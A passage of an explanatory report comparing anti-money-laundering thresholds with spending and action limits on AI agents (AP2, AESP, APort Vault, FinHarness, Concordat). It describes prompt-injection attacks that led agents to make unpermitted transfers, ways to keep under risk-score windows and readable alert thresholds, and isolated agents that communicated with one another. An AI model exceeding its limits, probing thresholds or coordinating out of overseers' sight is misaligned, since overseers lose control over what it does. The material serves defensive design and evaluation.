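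Keeping the $10,000 threshold for money services businesses and raising it for banks would be more precise. Money services businesses filed only about 3% of CTRs in fiscal 2019 to 2023, but IRS investigators find those reports especially useful in tax fraud cases. Banks file most of the rest and usually know their customers better. Launderers might respond by taking more of their cash to banks, so the change would work only if banks monitored well for suspicious activity.

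### Cutting reports without raising the threshold

Banks can already exempt some customers from CTRs, but larger banks told GAO that they seldom do. To exempt an ordinary business, a bank must file a form, review the customer every year and check that no more than half of its revenue comes from excluded activities such as money transmission or lottery sales. Filing CTRs with software can take less effort than exempting the customer, with less risk of a mistake.

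Simpler exemptions have support from both sides. IRS and Secret Service officials were willing to exempt more low-risk cash businesses, such as well-established restaurants and petrol stations. But exempting whole industries would remove only a small share of reports. CTRs that name a food shop, restaurant, bar or petrol station make up at most 15% of all those filed, and about 10% of those that agencies opened in fiscal 2023. Exempting particular businesses whose takings the bank knows well would probably lose fewer useful reports than exempting whole industries.

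Unclear aggregation rules also create some of the work. One large bank collects details of the person at the counter from $500 upwards, in case they return later the same day and the total passes $10,000. Other banks collect these details for every cash transaction, while three large ones do so only above $10,000. A higher threshold would not settle which practice is correct. Clearer rules could spare many customers from giving details that never go into a report.

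GAO recommended that FinCEN clarify these rules, drop CTR questions that investigators rarely use, set goals for the reports' usefulness and reduce the number of reports that nobody uses. FinCEN agreed with all four recommendations. GAO's *Money Laundering* (1994) had already concluded that the government could substantially reduce the number of CTRs without endangering law enforcement.

### Where the proposals stand

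In September 2026, eleven months after the STREAMLINE Act was introduced, the $10,000 threshold was still in force. A 2021 law required the Treasury to report by January 2022 on whether to adjust the thresholds. At a hearing on 15 September 2026, the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee complained that the report was still overdue.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that his department was "in the midst of this", PYMNTS reported. He wants to combine higher thresholds with credit for how long a bank has known its customer, mainly to help small community banks. He gave no amounts or date. *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026), a law-firm bulletin of 27 November, lists several other changes to money-laundering rules but no new reporting thresholds.

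Bessent's idea resembles a customer baseline, because a bank that has seen a bakery's takings for ten years learns little from another $12,000 deposit. However, a long relationship doesn't show that the bank understands the customer. The higher threshold would also make old accounts more valuable to launderers, who could pay the owners to deposit cash for them. A bank would therefore need to check that the deposits still fit the business before applying it.

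## Spending limits on AI agents

An AI agent can make hundreds of payments before anyone reads a report about them, so its principal needs a limit that blocks payments. Engineers have proposed several such limits since 2025. Their effect depends largely on which payments they add together, as with Irene's companies.

### Authorising a purchase in advance

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It gives AI agents a common way to prove to shops and payment companies that a principal authorised a purchase. The proof is a mandate, a digital document whose signature shows whether anyone has altered it.

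Suppose Gwen wants an AI agent to buy a pair of running shoes once they cost less than $200. She may be asleep when the price falls, so she authorises the purchase in advance. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, this takes five steps.

1. The AI agent drafts an open mandate, which sets conditions such as the shop, the highest price and the card to use.
2. Gwen reads the conditions on a screen that runs no language model and confirms them, for instance with a fingerprint. The software behind the screen then signs the mandate.
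3. When the price falls, the shop sends the AI agent a signed record of the basket. The AI agent signs a closed mandate for exactly that purchase and attaches Gwen's open one.
4. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the signatures and compares the purchase with Gwen's conditions. The card network does the same if it takes part. If everything matches, the credential provider releases a payment token for that purchase.
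5. The shop checks a second mandate, which covers the items, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that basket.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires a closed mandate to name the payee, the amount and the card or account, and to contain a code computed from the shop's signed basket. The code stops anyone from using the mandate for a different basket.

Only deterministic software, which always gives the same answer for the same input, may carry out these checks. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. It therefore treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. However, one company may play several or all of the roles. If the firm that supplies Gwen's AI agent also runs the confirmation screen and the wallet, one fault in its systems could defeat several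 checks.

### An optional budget

A maximum price limits a single payment. AP2 also has an optional budget, which limits the total of all payments approved under a mandate.

The budget applies alongside a condition on how often the AI agent may reuse the mandate. Gwen could allow one purchase a month, 12 in all, with a budget of $1,000. The budget applies only to the whole life of the mandate, so the AI agent could spend all $1,000 in the first month unless she also sets a maximum for each payment. AP2's sample open mandate has no budget. It allows payments of up to $200 to one shop and expires after an hour.

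Without permission to reuse a mandate, the AI agent may make only one purchase with it, and must not submit a second closed mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. But AP2 places this duty on the shopping agent, a role it expects a language model to play, and says only that wallets, networks and processors "may" reject overlapping mandates. A badly built agent could submit five $200 purchases at once, and AP2 would allow the wallet, network and processor to accept all five. AP2 suggests putting the signing key behind deterministic code that refuses to sign twice. Requiring the wallet to reject overlapping mandates as well would be safer.

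Each budget also applies to only one mandate. If Gwen signs four mandates with a $500 budget each, her AI agents can spend $2,000, because AP2 defines no total limit across mandates. An ordinary daily limit on her card could catch this, but only if all four mandates use the same card.

A spending limit can also fail if its unit is unclear. AP2 expresses payment amounts in cents, so 27999 means $279.99, but its example budget is "1000.00" with no stated unit. If one program writes 100000 to mean $1,000 and another reads it as dollars, the limit becomes $100,000.

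### Who keeps the running total

A signature can prove that Gwen set a $1,000 budget, but not how much of it is left, so someone has to store the running total between payments. *What your agent platform must present for the gate to verify*, documentation from FARIGATE, a vendor that checks AI agents' mandates, says its product records AP2's budget and reuse conditions but doesn't yet enforce them across payments, though this is planned. A mandate passing through the product could therefore carry a budget that the product doesn't apply.

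Bernstein's *Verifiable spending mandates* describes software that keeps a running total of spending on each task and refuses any payment that would take it above the cap. No language model takes part in the decision. The principal can also revoke a mandate, and the software then refuses further actions under it. The documentation explains what the software is meant to do, but gives no evidence of how it performs under attack or when many requests arrive at once.

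AP2 has had little use outside trials. On 28 July 2026, Lumar (2026), a company that assesses websites' readiness for AI agents, described it as in "early pilots" and found no verified production deployment by a third party. Google donated the protocol in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body whose working groups will continue to develop it.

BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a rival to AP2, lists objections to it, including that a compromised AI agent keeps running until someone notices and that AP2 keeps no record of the policy that permitted a payment. The objections use mandate names from an earlier version of AP2. In the current version, Gwen's signed conditions can serve as evidence in a dispute, which largely answers the objection about records. For compromised agents, AP2 recommends early expiry dates and tells developers of shopping agents to give users a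 way to manage active mandates, but this is weaker than letting Gwen cancel a mandate directly with the wallet that enforces it.

### Eight checks before a signature

Wang (2026), in *AESP*, proposes a more detailed design for AI agents that pay from cryptocurrency wallets. The owner writes one or more policies for each AI agent. Separate software holds the signing key, without which no payment can go ahead, and tests each request against a policy in a fixed order:

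1. The amount is within the limit for one payment.
2. The time is within the permitted hours.
3. The recipient's address is on the approved list.
4. The blockchain is on the approved list.
5. The type of operation is on the approved list.
6. If the policy requires a review of the first payment, the AI agent has already made a successful payment under that policy.
7. The wallet would still hold the minimum balance.
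8. The daily, weekly and monthly totals would stay within their limits.

If a request fails, the software tries the AI agent's next policy. If no policy permits the payment, it asks the owner, who by default has 30 minutes to answer. Raising a spending limit requires the owner's fingerprint or face scan.

Two of these checks are weaker than they look. An empty list of approved addresses permits every address. The sixth check covers only the first payment under a policy, not the first payment to each recipient. Once the owner has approved a $1 purchase from one shop, the AI agent can pay the other addresses on the list without a review.

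The eighth check reserves the amount in the same step, as in Omar's example. Once the software releases a signature, it counts the money as spent even if the payment has not gone through, because the AI agent could still send the payment later. The drawback is that an abandoned payment uses up part of the allowance.

The daily and weekly totals use rolling windows. Wang also calls the monthly total rolling in one place, but defines it by calendar month in the list of policy fields. The difference is large under Wang's sample policy, which allows 100 units per payment, 500 a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month. If the units are dollars, an AI agent could spend $500 a day on four days in every seven. Over 30 days centred on the end of a month, it could spend $4,500 before the monthly reset and $4,500 after it, for a total of $9,000, whereas a rolling 30-day limit would allow $5,000.

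Spending limits work only if the AI agent cannot bypass them to reach the signing key. Wang says the policy guarantee is void if the agent can call the signing functions directly. The owner can freeze an agent, but a freeze does not recall payments already signed.

### When any one policy can approve

Under this design, an AI agent may have several policies, and a payment goes through if any one of them allows it. Wang intends this for granting separate permissions, such as one for daily purchases and another for emergencies. The drawback is that the most permissive policy determines the outcome. If the everyday policy refuses a $900 payment but the emergency policy allows up to $1,000, the payment goes through without anyone checking that there is an emergency.

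The software keeps spending totals for each AI agent and each asset, not for each policy, so spending under one policy also counts when the software checks another. It also deducts sub-agents' spending from the parent agent's budget. But an owner's separate AI agents have separate totals, and Wang describes no combined limit for them. Different assets also have separate limits, and the same digital dollar on two blockchains counts as two assets.

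| AI agents and policies, with a daily limit of $500 unless stated | Most they can spend in 24 hours |
|---|---:|
| One AI agent, two policies | $500 |
| One AI agent, a second policy with a limit of $2,000 | $2,000 |
| One AI agent with three sub-agents | $500 |
| One AI agent, dollars on two blockchains | $1,000 |
| Three separate AI agents, dollars on two blockchains | $3,000 |

When policies share a running total, spending under one can block purchases under another. Suppose one policy allows $300 a day at a paper supplier and another allows $200 a day at an ink supplier. If the AI agent spends $250 on paper, the ink policy will block a $20 cartridge because the shared total would be $270. The owner then has to approve the cartridge or raise the ink limit, which also allows more spending on ink on days when the agent buys no paper. Separate counters for each supplier, with one overall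 limit above them, would work better. The overall limit should cover all the owner's AI agents, with their spending converted into one currency.

### Testing a check with real attacks

The best evidence on payment controls for AI agents comes from *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026). In a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, people tried to talk an AI agent at a simulated bank into sending money to recipients its policy did not permit. Uchibeke then replayed 4,371 of their attempts against 14 models from eight developers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

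Each attempt belonged to one of five policy levels. The table gives the share of trials in which the AI agent asked for a transfer when nothing checked its requests:

| Level | Permitted recipients | Largest payment | Other conditions | Trials | Asked for a transfer |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Anyone | $50,000 | None | 19,594 | 10.9% |
| 2 | Three | $2,500 | None | 25,901 | 3.0% |
| 3 | One | $500 | Daily cap | 15,969 | 0.1% |
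| 4 | One | $1,000 | Caps and audit codes | 34,972 | 79.4% |
| 5 | None | None | No payments at all | 22,320 | 25.3% |

A request is not necessarily a failure, because at Level 4 the instructions told the AI agent to pay the approved recipient if the documents were in order, and nearly all requests named that recipient.

Uchibeke compared two architectures using the same models, instructions and attacks. In one, the bank carried out whatever transfer the model requested. In the other, deterministic software first checked each request against the policy and could refuse it. A total of 225,964 trials finished across the two architectures.

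| | Model alone | With the external check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Levels 2 to 4, trials | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Trials with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Trials with an unpermitted transfer | 140 (0.18%) | 0 |
| Level 5, trials | 22,320 | 20,109 |
| Trials with an unpermitted transfer | 5,362 (24%) | 0 |

The trial counts differ because some planned trials did not finish. In 68,970 pairs of trials at Levels 2 to 4, matched by model and attack, the model alone made 105 unpermitted transfers and the checked version made none.

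There were no failures in 69,297 trials, but many trials came from the same contest sessions and resembled each other, so Uchibeke counts the 790 sessions instead. The true failure rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 790, or 0.38% of sessions, at 95% confidence.

The result is also close to what the design guarantees. Software that checks recipients against a list will refuse anyone who isn't on it, unless the software has a fault or the AI agent can bypass it. At Level 5 it refuses everything. The trials are evidence that this implementation withstood real attempts while still allowing permitted payments. They don't show how often it would obstruct honest customers, because every request came from an attack. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, but has published the trial data and analysis script, so others can recalculate the main results.

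### Limits in the instructions

A principal can also tell an AI agent not to spend more than a certain amount, which costs nothing and sometimes works well. Five of the 14 models made no unpermitted transfer at Levels 2 to 4 even without the check.

But a low average success rate doesn't justify leaving out the check, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.18% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would give an 84% chance of at least one unpermitted transfer. The successes in Uchibeke's data were not independent, since one session accounts for 67 of the 140. Most attackers would therefore have a lower chance than this, but one who found a weakness could use it repeatedly.

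The Level 5 instructions told the model to request the transfer and said that a guard would stop it. The model-alone trials had no guard, and money moved in 24% of them. This is weak evidence of how easily people can fool the models, but a company that tells an AI agent to rely on an external check has to make sure the check is running.

Instructions are especially weak for cumulative limits. To follow "spend no more than $500 a day", a model needs an accurate total of everything it has spent that day, including in other conversations and through other copies. An external counter can supply that total, but the same counter could then block the payment without relying on the model. Instructions are still useful for things a counter can't check, such as whether the agent is buying the right shoes.

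An external check on recipients can still allow harmful payments to approved recipients. With the check in place, 25,370 trials at Levels 2 to 4 ended with a payment to an approved recipient, and all of them began with an attack on the system. Uchibeke did not judge whether those payments were legitimate. If an attacker can prompt 50 payments of $1,000 to an approved supplier, the check will allow all of them, and only a cumulative limit keeps the loss below $50,000.

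### Testing a total

APort Vault measures payments to forbidden recipients, not totals above a limit. Of the 187 transfer requests that the check refused at Levels 2 to 4, 148 named a forbidden recipient and only 13 broke a limit. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence on whether a daily cap holds when an AI agent makes many small payments.

Wang has published a test plan for AESP but no results. The 208 software tests that come with AESP check that the program follows its specification. The plan calls for 1,000 unauthorised requests and 500 legitimate ones. The target is to block at least 90% of the unauthorised requests automatically, while stopping or referring to the owner at most 5% of the legitimate ones. The plan does not yet define how to count a request that fails a check, since the full design refers such requests to the owner instead of blocking them.

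The 90% target is also too easy to reach without controlling totals. About 950 of the unauthorised requests break a single rule, such as the limit on one payment. About 50 obey every rule when checked one at a time but form a suspicious pattern together, such as using up the daily allowance within minutes. The design could miss all 50 and still block about 95% of unauthorised requests.

A better test would set a combined limit of $500, start ten copies of an AI agent, and have each request $100 at the same moment. The system fails if more than $500 leaves the wallet, so no one has to judge anyone's intentions. Repeating the test with several policies, mandates and currencies would show which of them let the agents spend more than the limit.

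## Applying financial limits to AI agents' other actions

A spending limit can hold ten copies of an AI agent to one combined total because payments meet four conditions. They share a unit, so software can add them up. Someone can establish whose payments they are. Every payment passes through a bank or wallet that can count and block it. Finally, harm grows roughly with the total, so losing $2,000 is about twice as bad as losing $1,000. AI agents also delete records, send messages, change permissions and query databases, and these actions do not always meet these conditions.

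### An export of 20,000 records

Suppose Tessa runs a mail-order company and uses an AI agent to answer questions about its customers. The AI agent may export up to 100 customer records per request. One day she starts ten copies, and each makes 20 requests. The company also has a limit of 5,000 exported records a day, but its effect depends on whose exports the software adds together:

| What the software adds up | Records | Effect of a 5,000 limit |
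|---|---:|---|
| Each request separately | 100 | None |
| Each copy's requests | 2,000 | None |
| All copies under one principal | 20,000 | Refuses everything after the 50th request |

The company can detect the combined export only by adding up the records exported by all copies of the agent acting for the same principal. If it lowered the limit per copy to 500 records, 40 copies could still export 20,000.

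Other practices would help less. A report modelled on the CTR would show the 20,000 records if it combined the copies, but only after the records had left. Attaching Tessa's name to each request, as the travel rule requires for transfers, would make the total easy to calculate but would not stop any of the requests. Random review would almost certainly select at least one of the 200 requests, but would help only if the reviewer looked up the others.

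The company could also count all data leaving the customer database toward a single limit, whoever requests it. This catches the combined total even if nobody knows that the ten copies belong to Tessa. But the limit has to be high enough to cover all her colleagues' exports as well, and one careless principal can use up everyone's allowance.

Engineers at Microsoft mistakenly tracked each AI agent's spending separately while testing TokenOps, a system that limits what agents spend on calls to language models. Two agents sharing a $2 budget for one task could therefore spend $4 in total while passing every check. The engineers fixed this by moving the count to a shared ledger.

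A shared ledger can still be out of date. By default, TokenOps checks a local copy of the total and updates the ledger just after each call. If Tessa's company did this, and all ten copies of the agent requested 100 more when the total stood at 4,900, every request could be approved and the total could reach 5,900. Exports need the stricter method, in which the software checks the total and reserves the amount in one step.

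### What to count

Unlike dollars, exported records can overlap, so their total can overstate how many people are exposed. If ten copies of an agent each export 2,000 customer records, the total is 20,000, but the number of people exposed could be anywhere from 2,000, if every copy exports the same customers, to 20,000, if none overlap. To count people, the software has to keep a record of which customers it has already counted, though it can store coded identifiers instead of their details.

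US law already contains a cumulative limit on personal data. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), in effect since April 2025, prohibits or restricts certain deals that could give countries of concern access to Americans' data in bulk. Under CustomsMobile's *§ 202.205*, the data count covers the preceding 12 months and combines transactions between the same two parties. The rule also prohibits evasion.

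It sets a separate threshold for each type of data instead of using a common unit. The thresholds, listed in a *data security program cheat sheet*, are more than 100 people for human genomic data, 1,000 for biometric identifiers, 10,000 for health or financial data and 100,000 for certain personal identifiers. If a dataset combines several types, the lowest of their thresholds applies. If Tessa's 20,000 customers were all Americans and their records went to one such foreign buyer, the total would count as bulk if the records included financial data, but not if they included only the personal identifiers.

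Separate counters suit AI agents for the same reason. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers AI agents that help run computer networks, proposes separate budgets for tool calls, text, time and the risk of making a forbidden change. When a budget runs out, the agent must stop, ask for help or undo its work.

If each action has its own limit, an AI agent can reach every limit on the same day. If it may delete 100 records, send 100 emails and export 100 files, the company has to be able to tolerate all three together. The company could instead give each action a number of points, say 1 for an email and 10 for a deletion, and limit the total. But someone would have to make up the point values, and an AI agent could use its whole allowance on whichever action had been given too few points.

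### When harm does not follow the total

| Action | What to count | How harm grows | Whether the company can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying or exporting records | Different people | Usually with the total, but combined details can reveal more | Not once the data has left |
| Deleting records | Records | Little while backups exist, then suddenly | Yes, while backups exist |
| Sending messages | Messages and recipients | Usually with the total | No |
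| Changing permissions | No good unit | One change can be enough | Only the setting, not what someone did with it |

A cumulative limit works best for exports and messages but badly for permissions, because an AI agent that makes itself an administrator with its first change may be able to raise all its other limits. A person should approve each permission change, and no AI agent should be able to change its own limits.

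Queries can do harm that counting records doesn't reveal. Tessa's AI agent might look up birthdays in one table, addresses in another and orders for medical equipment in a third. Combined, even a few of these records can show which customers are ill. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a similar problem, where one AI agent reads sensitive data and another later writes related values into a message or form. Neither agent has to be malicious, and a counter on the export tool would show zero for both. The company would have to trace the data from one agent to the other, as an investigator traces money between accounts.

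Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, extend the idea of accumulation to "accumulative AI risk", which develops as people's interactions with AI repeat, build on one another or persist over time. For example, someone may repeatedly ask an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be acceptable, but together the replies could make it harder for that person to consider another explanation. Li and colleagues argue that safety assessments underestimate such harm through "trajectory neglect", which means looking only at single outputs, identifiable incidents or vivid catastrophes.

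They give three reasons why the harm is hard to see: no single event draws attention to it, a user's isolation may cause heavy use as well as result from it, and researchers have to decide what to measure, for how long and against what baseline. A bank does not face these problems when it adds up cash deposits.

The paper argues from social media research and does not measure how often AI causes such harm. It also gives little support for a simple cap, because repetition can also help people and limiting conversation length would not address every cause. For AI agents that use tools, the paper is a good argument for examining sequences of actions, but not for any particular limit.

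### A risk score that fades

If actions have no common unit, software can score how risky each one looks and combine the scores. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FINHARNESS*, test such a system on AI agents that do financial work, such as handling loan applications. It keeps a score for the session, based on the user's messages:

new score = the larger of (new warning signal) and (0.7 × old score)

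A signal of 0.20 fades to 0.14 after one harmless message and to about 0.10 after two. Ten signals of 0.20 in a row still give a score of 0.20, because the formula takes the larger value instead of adding them. Some stronger warning signs, such as a made-up approval code, stop the score from fading for the rest of the session.

Before each tool call, FinHarness takes the higher of the session score and the proposed call's score, then adds up the last five of these values. If the sum exceeds 1.0, a more capable language model judges the call instead of a cheaper one. In one example, five steps each score 0.22. The sum is 0.88 after four steps and 1.10 after the fifth, so the more capable model judges the fifth call.

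An attacker can take any number of steps without the five-step sum exceeding 1.0, as long as each step scores 0.20 or below. If each of Tessa's export requests scored 0.10, the lowest value on FinHarness's permission scale, the sum would reach 0.50 after five requests and stay there for the other 195. A five-step window detects a short burst of suspicious behaviour, but it can't replace a count of records.

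In a test with 107 attacks and 107 legitimate tasks, FinHarness cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.3% to 15.0%. The share of legitimate tasks approved fell from 41.1% to 39.3%. But using the more capable judge at every step, without FinHarness's scores, cut successful attacks to 17.8%, and the difference between the two results is not statistically significant.

The running sum also did not separate attacks from ordinary work. It sent 19.8% of steps in attacks and 20.3% of steps in legitimate tasks to the more capable judge. Adding up the scores therefore probably explains little of the improvement. FinHarness also gives its warnings to the AI agent, which led the agent to refuse more attacks by itself. Jia and colleagues ran each case once and did not test attackers who knew the scores and limits.

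### AI agents that start other AI agents

A total per principal works only if the software can link each AI agent to its principal, which becomes harder when AI agents create others. Suppose Tessa's AI agent may export 5,000 records and starts four sub-agents. If each sub-agent receives a new allowance of 5,000, the five agents can export 25,000 records in total.

*Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for AI agents, avoids this by subtracting each sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. If each sub-agent receives 1,000, the parent keeps 1,000 and the total stays at 5,000. A sub-agent cannot be unlimited where its parent is limited. Concordat applies this to text, tool calls and dollars, but the same method would work for records.

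An early version accepted negative amounts, so giving a sub-agent an allowance of −1,000 would have raised the parent agent's from 5,000 to 6,000. The developers have fixed this, but the mistake shows that code that divides a limit needs testing as carefully as code that enforces it.

Dividing the allowance also prevents copies from exceeding it when they act at the same moment, because each has its own share. However, some of the allowance may be wasted, as when one sub-agent runs out at 1,000 while another has used only 50. A shared counter makes better use of the allowance but has to handle simultaneous requests correctly.

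The operator also has to control how new AI agents start. If a sub-agent opens an account with another provider, its actions there are not counted in the total, like a money mule's transactions at another bank. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated with one another during the Hugging Face hacking incident. This is evidence that totals must combine the actions of multiple AI agents.

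### Linking actions when the purpose is unclear

A company that limits its AI agents' actions needs a control that works without knowing anyone's purpose. A bank can ask a customer why he split a deposit, and a court can decide whether he meant to evade a report. An AI agent can also give a reason, but the reason may come from an attacker's instructions. Fines and prison sentences don't deter agents either, although a company could punish an employee who starts extra copies of an agent to get round a limit.

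Linking actions by task is more practical. HMRC treats all payments on one invoice as linked, and TokenOps similarly attaches one identifier to every call in a task, including calls by other AI agents. Tessa's company could number each job and limit how many records are exported for it. The software has to assign the number, because an AI agent that chose its own could start a new total whenever it reached the limit.

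Some links between actions will still be wrong. Tessa might need 4,000 records for a mailing in the morning and 4,000 for an unrelated study of returned goods in the afternoon. A limit of 5,000 per principal would stop the second job. The company could instead set a limit of 5,000 per job and a higher one, perhaps 10,000, for everything Tessa's AI agents do in a day. Form 8300 similarly combines a test based on time with one based on a connection between transactions.

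### Counting before the action happens

A payment needs the wallet's key, but a customer record can leave in an email attachment, a report or an answer to a question. A counter on the export tool misses these routes. Records are better counted at the database, because every route starts there. Messages are better counted at the mail server, and deletions at the storage system.

A limit on an AI agent's actions should measure the effects of its commands. An agent with access to a command line can delete 1,000 files with one instruction, but a limit on the number of tool calls would count this as one action.

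Sometimes the software can't measure an action's size until it is too late to limit it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that providers report how much text a model call used only after the call ends, so a budget can block the next call but can't stop a single call from exceeding it. A database can avoid this problem by counting a query's rows before releasing them. For deletions, *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends simulating high-risk actions first, which could show that a command would remove 50,000 records instead of 50.

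### Blocking what nobody can undo

A report comes too late for a message that an AI agent has already sent. Jia and colleagues compared checks before and after each tool call:

| Method | Successful attacks, check after | Successful attacks, check before | Legitimate tasks approved, after and before |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More capable judge at every step | 38.3% | 17.8% | 43.9% and 36.4% |
| FinHarness | 19.6% | 15.0% | 46.7% and 39.3% |

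When the judge was the only defense, checking actions afterwards left the attack success rate the same as with no judge. Checking them beforehand cut the rate by more than half but also stopped some legitimate work. A later check may still be enough for a change that someone can reverse.

Developers can make more actions reversible. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of AI agents, found that some designed actions so that users could undo them. A deletion can move records to a folder that the system empties after 30 days, and a mail server can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes. The limit on permanent deletions must then also cover emptying the folder.

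Many small changes can also exceed what the system can undo. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an AI agent that keeps an undo history of 50 operations. If the agent makes 60 edits before anyone checks them, the history no longer covers the first ten, although each edit was reversible when the agent made it. A pause after every 50 unchecked edits would prevent this.

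*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* suggests a compensating action when the original action can't be reversed. Tessa could send a correction to customers who received a wrong price, but she can't do anything similar for customers whose addresses have reached a stranger.

### More alerts than reviewers

Companies can require human approval in hard cases, and seven of the 35 developers in *The Perils of Agency* limited their AI agents' autonomy this way. But if 100 agents each ask for approval 20 times a day, reviewing the 2,000 requests at three minutes each takes 100 hours a day.

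Security teams already have too many alerts. Microsoft says they receive more than 50 data security alerts a day on average and review only 60% to 70% of them, though it gave these figures when announcing a product that summarises alerts, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. At that rate, a team would need about six days to review Tessa's 200 requests if each raised an alert. If the software combines them into one alert about 20,000 records, a reviewer can see what matters and deal with them in a few minutes.

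U.S. Bank limited its alerts to the number its staff could review and missed suspicious payments. A company using AI agents can avoid a similar failure by treating an agent's request for approval as refused if nobody answers it in time. A shortage of reviewers then slows the agents' work instead of letting actions through unchecked. The delays give managers a reason to hire more reviewers, but also to approve requests without reading them.

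### Baselines after a change of task or model

A bakery's takings usually change slowly, but an AI agent's activity can change suddenly if Tessa gives it a new job or its developer replaces the model. The old baseline can then cause false alarms about normal work, or let harmful actions go undetected because the old job involved more exports.

The company could keep a separate baseline for each combination of model version, task and tools, and apply a low fixed limit to each new combination until it has a record. It can also run a new model on copies of old tasks before giving it real access, which a bank can't do with a new customer.

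Ten copies doing the same job are in one respect a better peer group than ten bakeries, because they have identical instructions and tools. A copy that exports 2,000 records while the others export 50 stands out. But in Tessa's case all ten exported 2,000, so none looked unusual. Comparing copies will not reveal a fault they share or a malicious instruction they all receive, so the company also needs a baseline for their combined total.

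Microsoft sells software that scores employees' activity for signs of data theft and other insider risks. *Insider risk management for agents* extends it to AI agents, with indicators and a risk score designed for them. Public preview began in December 2025, and general release was planned by April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Insider risk management for risky agents* (2025). The announcements don't include detection or false-alarm rates.

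### Limits that an AI agent can read or test

An AI agent can plan its work better if it knows its limits. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file of rules that an AI agent reads before it acts. A sample card for payments raises a warning after more than three payments in an hour. An AI agent under an attacker's control could read this and make exactly three payments an hour to avoid the warning. Mavračić suggests encrypting parts of the card so that only overseers can read them.

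A blocking limit is unlikely to stay secret for long, because copies of an AI agent can each test a different amount and share the results. A limit on the principal's total still works when the copies know it, because knowing that the limit is 5,000 doesn't help them export 5,001 between them. Alerts are harder to test, but an operator should assume that an AI agent may learn their thresholds too.

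A check can also fail without anyone testing it. The coding AI agent with the 50-step undo history receives a warning if it makes the same tool call with the same details three times within 20 calls, which is useful when it gets stuck in a loop. But Tessa's copies ask for different customers each time, so their 200 requests would not trigger the warning.

### Where AI agents are easier to control

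A bank sees only its own part of a customer's activity, but a company that runs all its AI agents on one system can record every tool call, its result and the version of the rules in force at the time. The company can then replay those records under a different limit to see which actions it would have stopped.

It can also give each copy an identity at startup, so it doesn't have to infer ownership from shared addresses and wages, as a bank does with Irene's companies. It can also stop all the copies at once. TokenOps can halt every call in a task until an operator resumes it, whereas TD Bank could close the accounts David held there but not his accounts elsewhere.

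TokenOps also gives some evidence that a running total can help more than a stop button alone. As a task nears its budget, the system first switches it to a cheaper model and tells the AI agent to answer with what it has. Microsoft reports that, in 27 trials, the average cost per task fell from $0.068 to $0.014 and the share of tasks completed within budget rose from 67% to 96%. The sample is small, the results come from the system's developers, and limiting wasted spending on model calls is much easier than stopping someone who is trying to steal records.

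These advantages disappear when AI agents from several companies work together, because no operator has the full log or can stop all the agents. Complete logs also create a privacy risk. Li and colleagues warn that detecting harmful patterns can require sensitive histories, and recommend collecting little data and keeping it for a limited time. Tessa's company can enforce its export limit with coded customer identifiers and a running total, without storing a second copy of the records.

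### Which practices transfer

In the table, "evidence" means a test or documented fault involving AI agents. "Analogy" means the judgement rests on how the practice works in finance and on reasoning about AI agents.

| Practice | Condition in finance | Does it transfer? | Reason or change needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding transactions together | A common unit and a known customer | With changes | Add up all copies under a principal, with a separate count for each kind of action | Evidence for spending on model calls (Microsoft); analogy for other actions |
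| Limits that block payments | A point every payment passes through | With changes | Suitable for exports, messages and deletions; permission changes need individual approval | Evidence that checking first stops more attacks (Jia and colleagues); analogy for cumulative limits |
| Identifying owners | Reliable records of who controls an account | Yes, within one operator | Record each AI agent's principal and parent when it starts | Analogy |
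| Details attached to every transfer | Firms that already hold the details | Yes | Attach the principal and task to every action | Evidence for tracking spending (Microsoft); analogy for other actions |
| Making deliberate splitting a crime | A person whom a penalty can deter | No, for the AI agent | A penalty can apply only to the people responsible | Analogy |
| Searching for networks across banks | Someone who can see several banks' data | With changes | Easy within one operator, but harder across several | Analogy |
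| Customer baselines | Activity that changes slowly | With changes | Start again after a new task or model, and keep a fixed ceiling | Analogy |
| Secret thresholds | Few chances to test them | No, as the main defence | Copies can test a limit and share the results | Analogy |
| Random review | A reviewer who can see related transactions | Yes | Show the reviewer the principal's total | Analogy |
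| Reports after the event | Time to recover the loss | With changes | Use them alone only for reversible actions | Evidence from financial tasks (Jia and colleagues); analogy for other actions |
| Human review of alerts | Enough reviewers | With changes | Combine related alerts, and refuse requests that nobody answers | Analogy |
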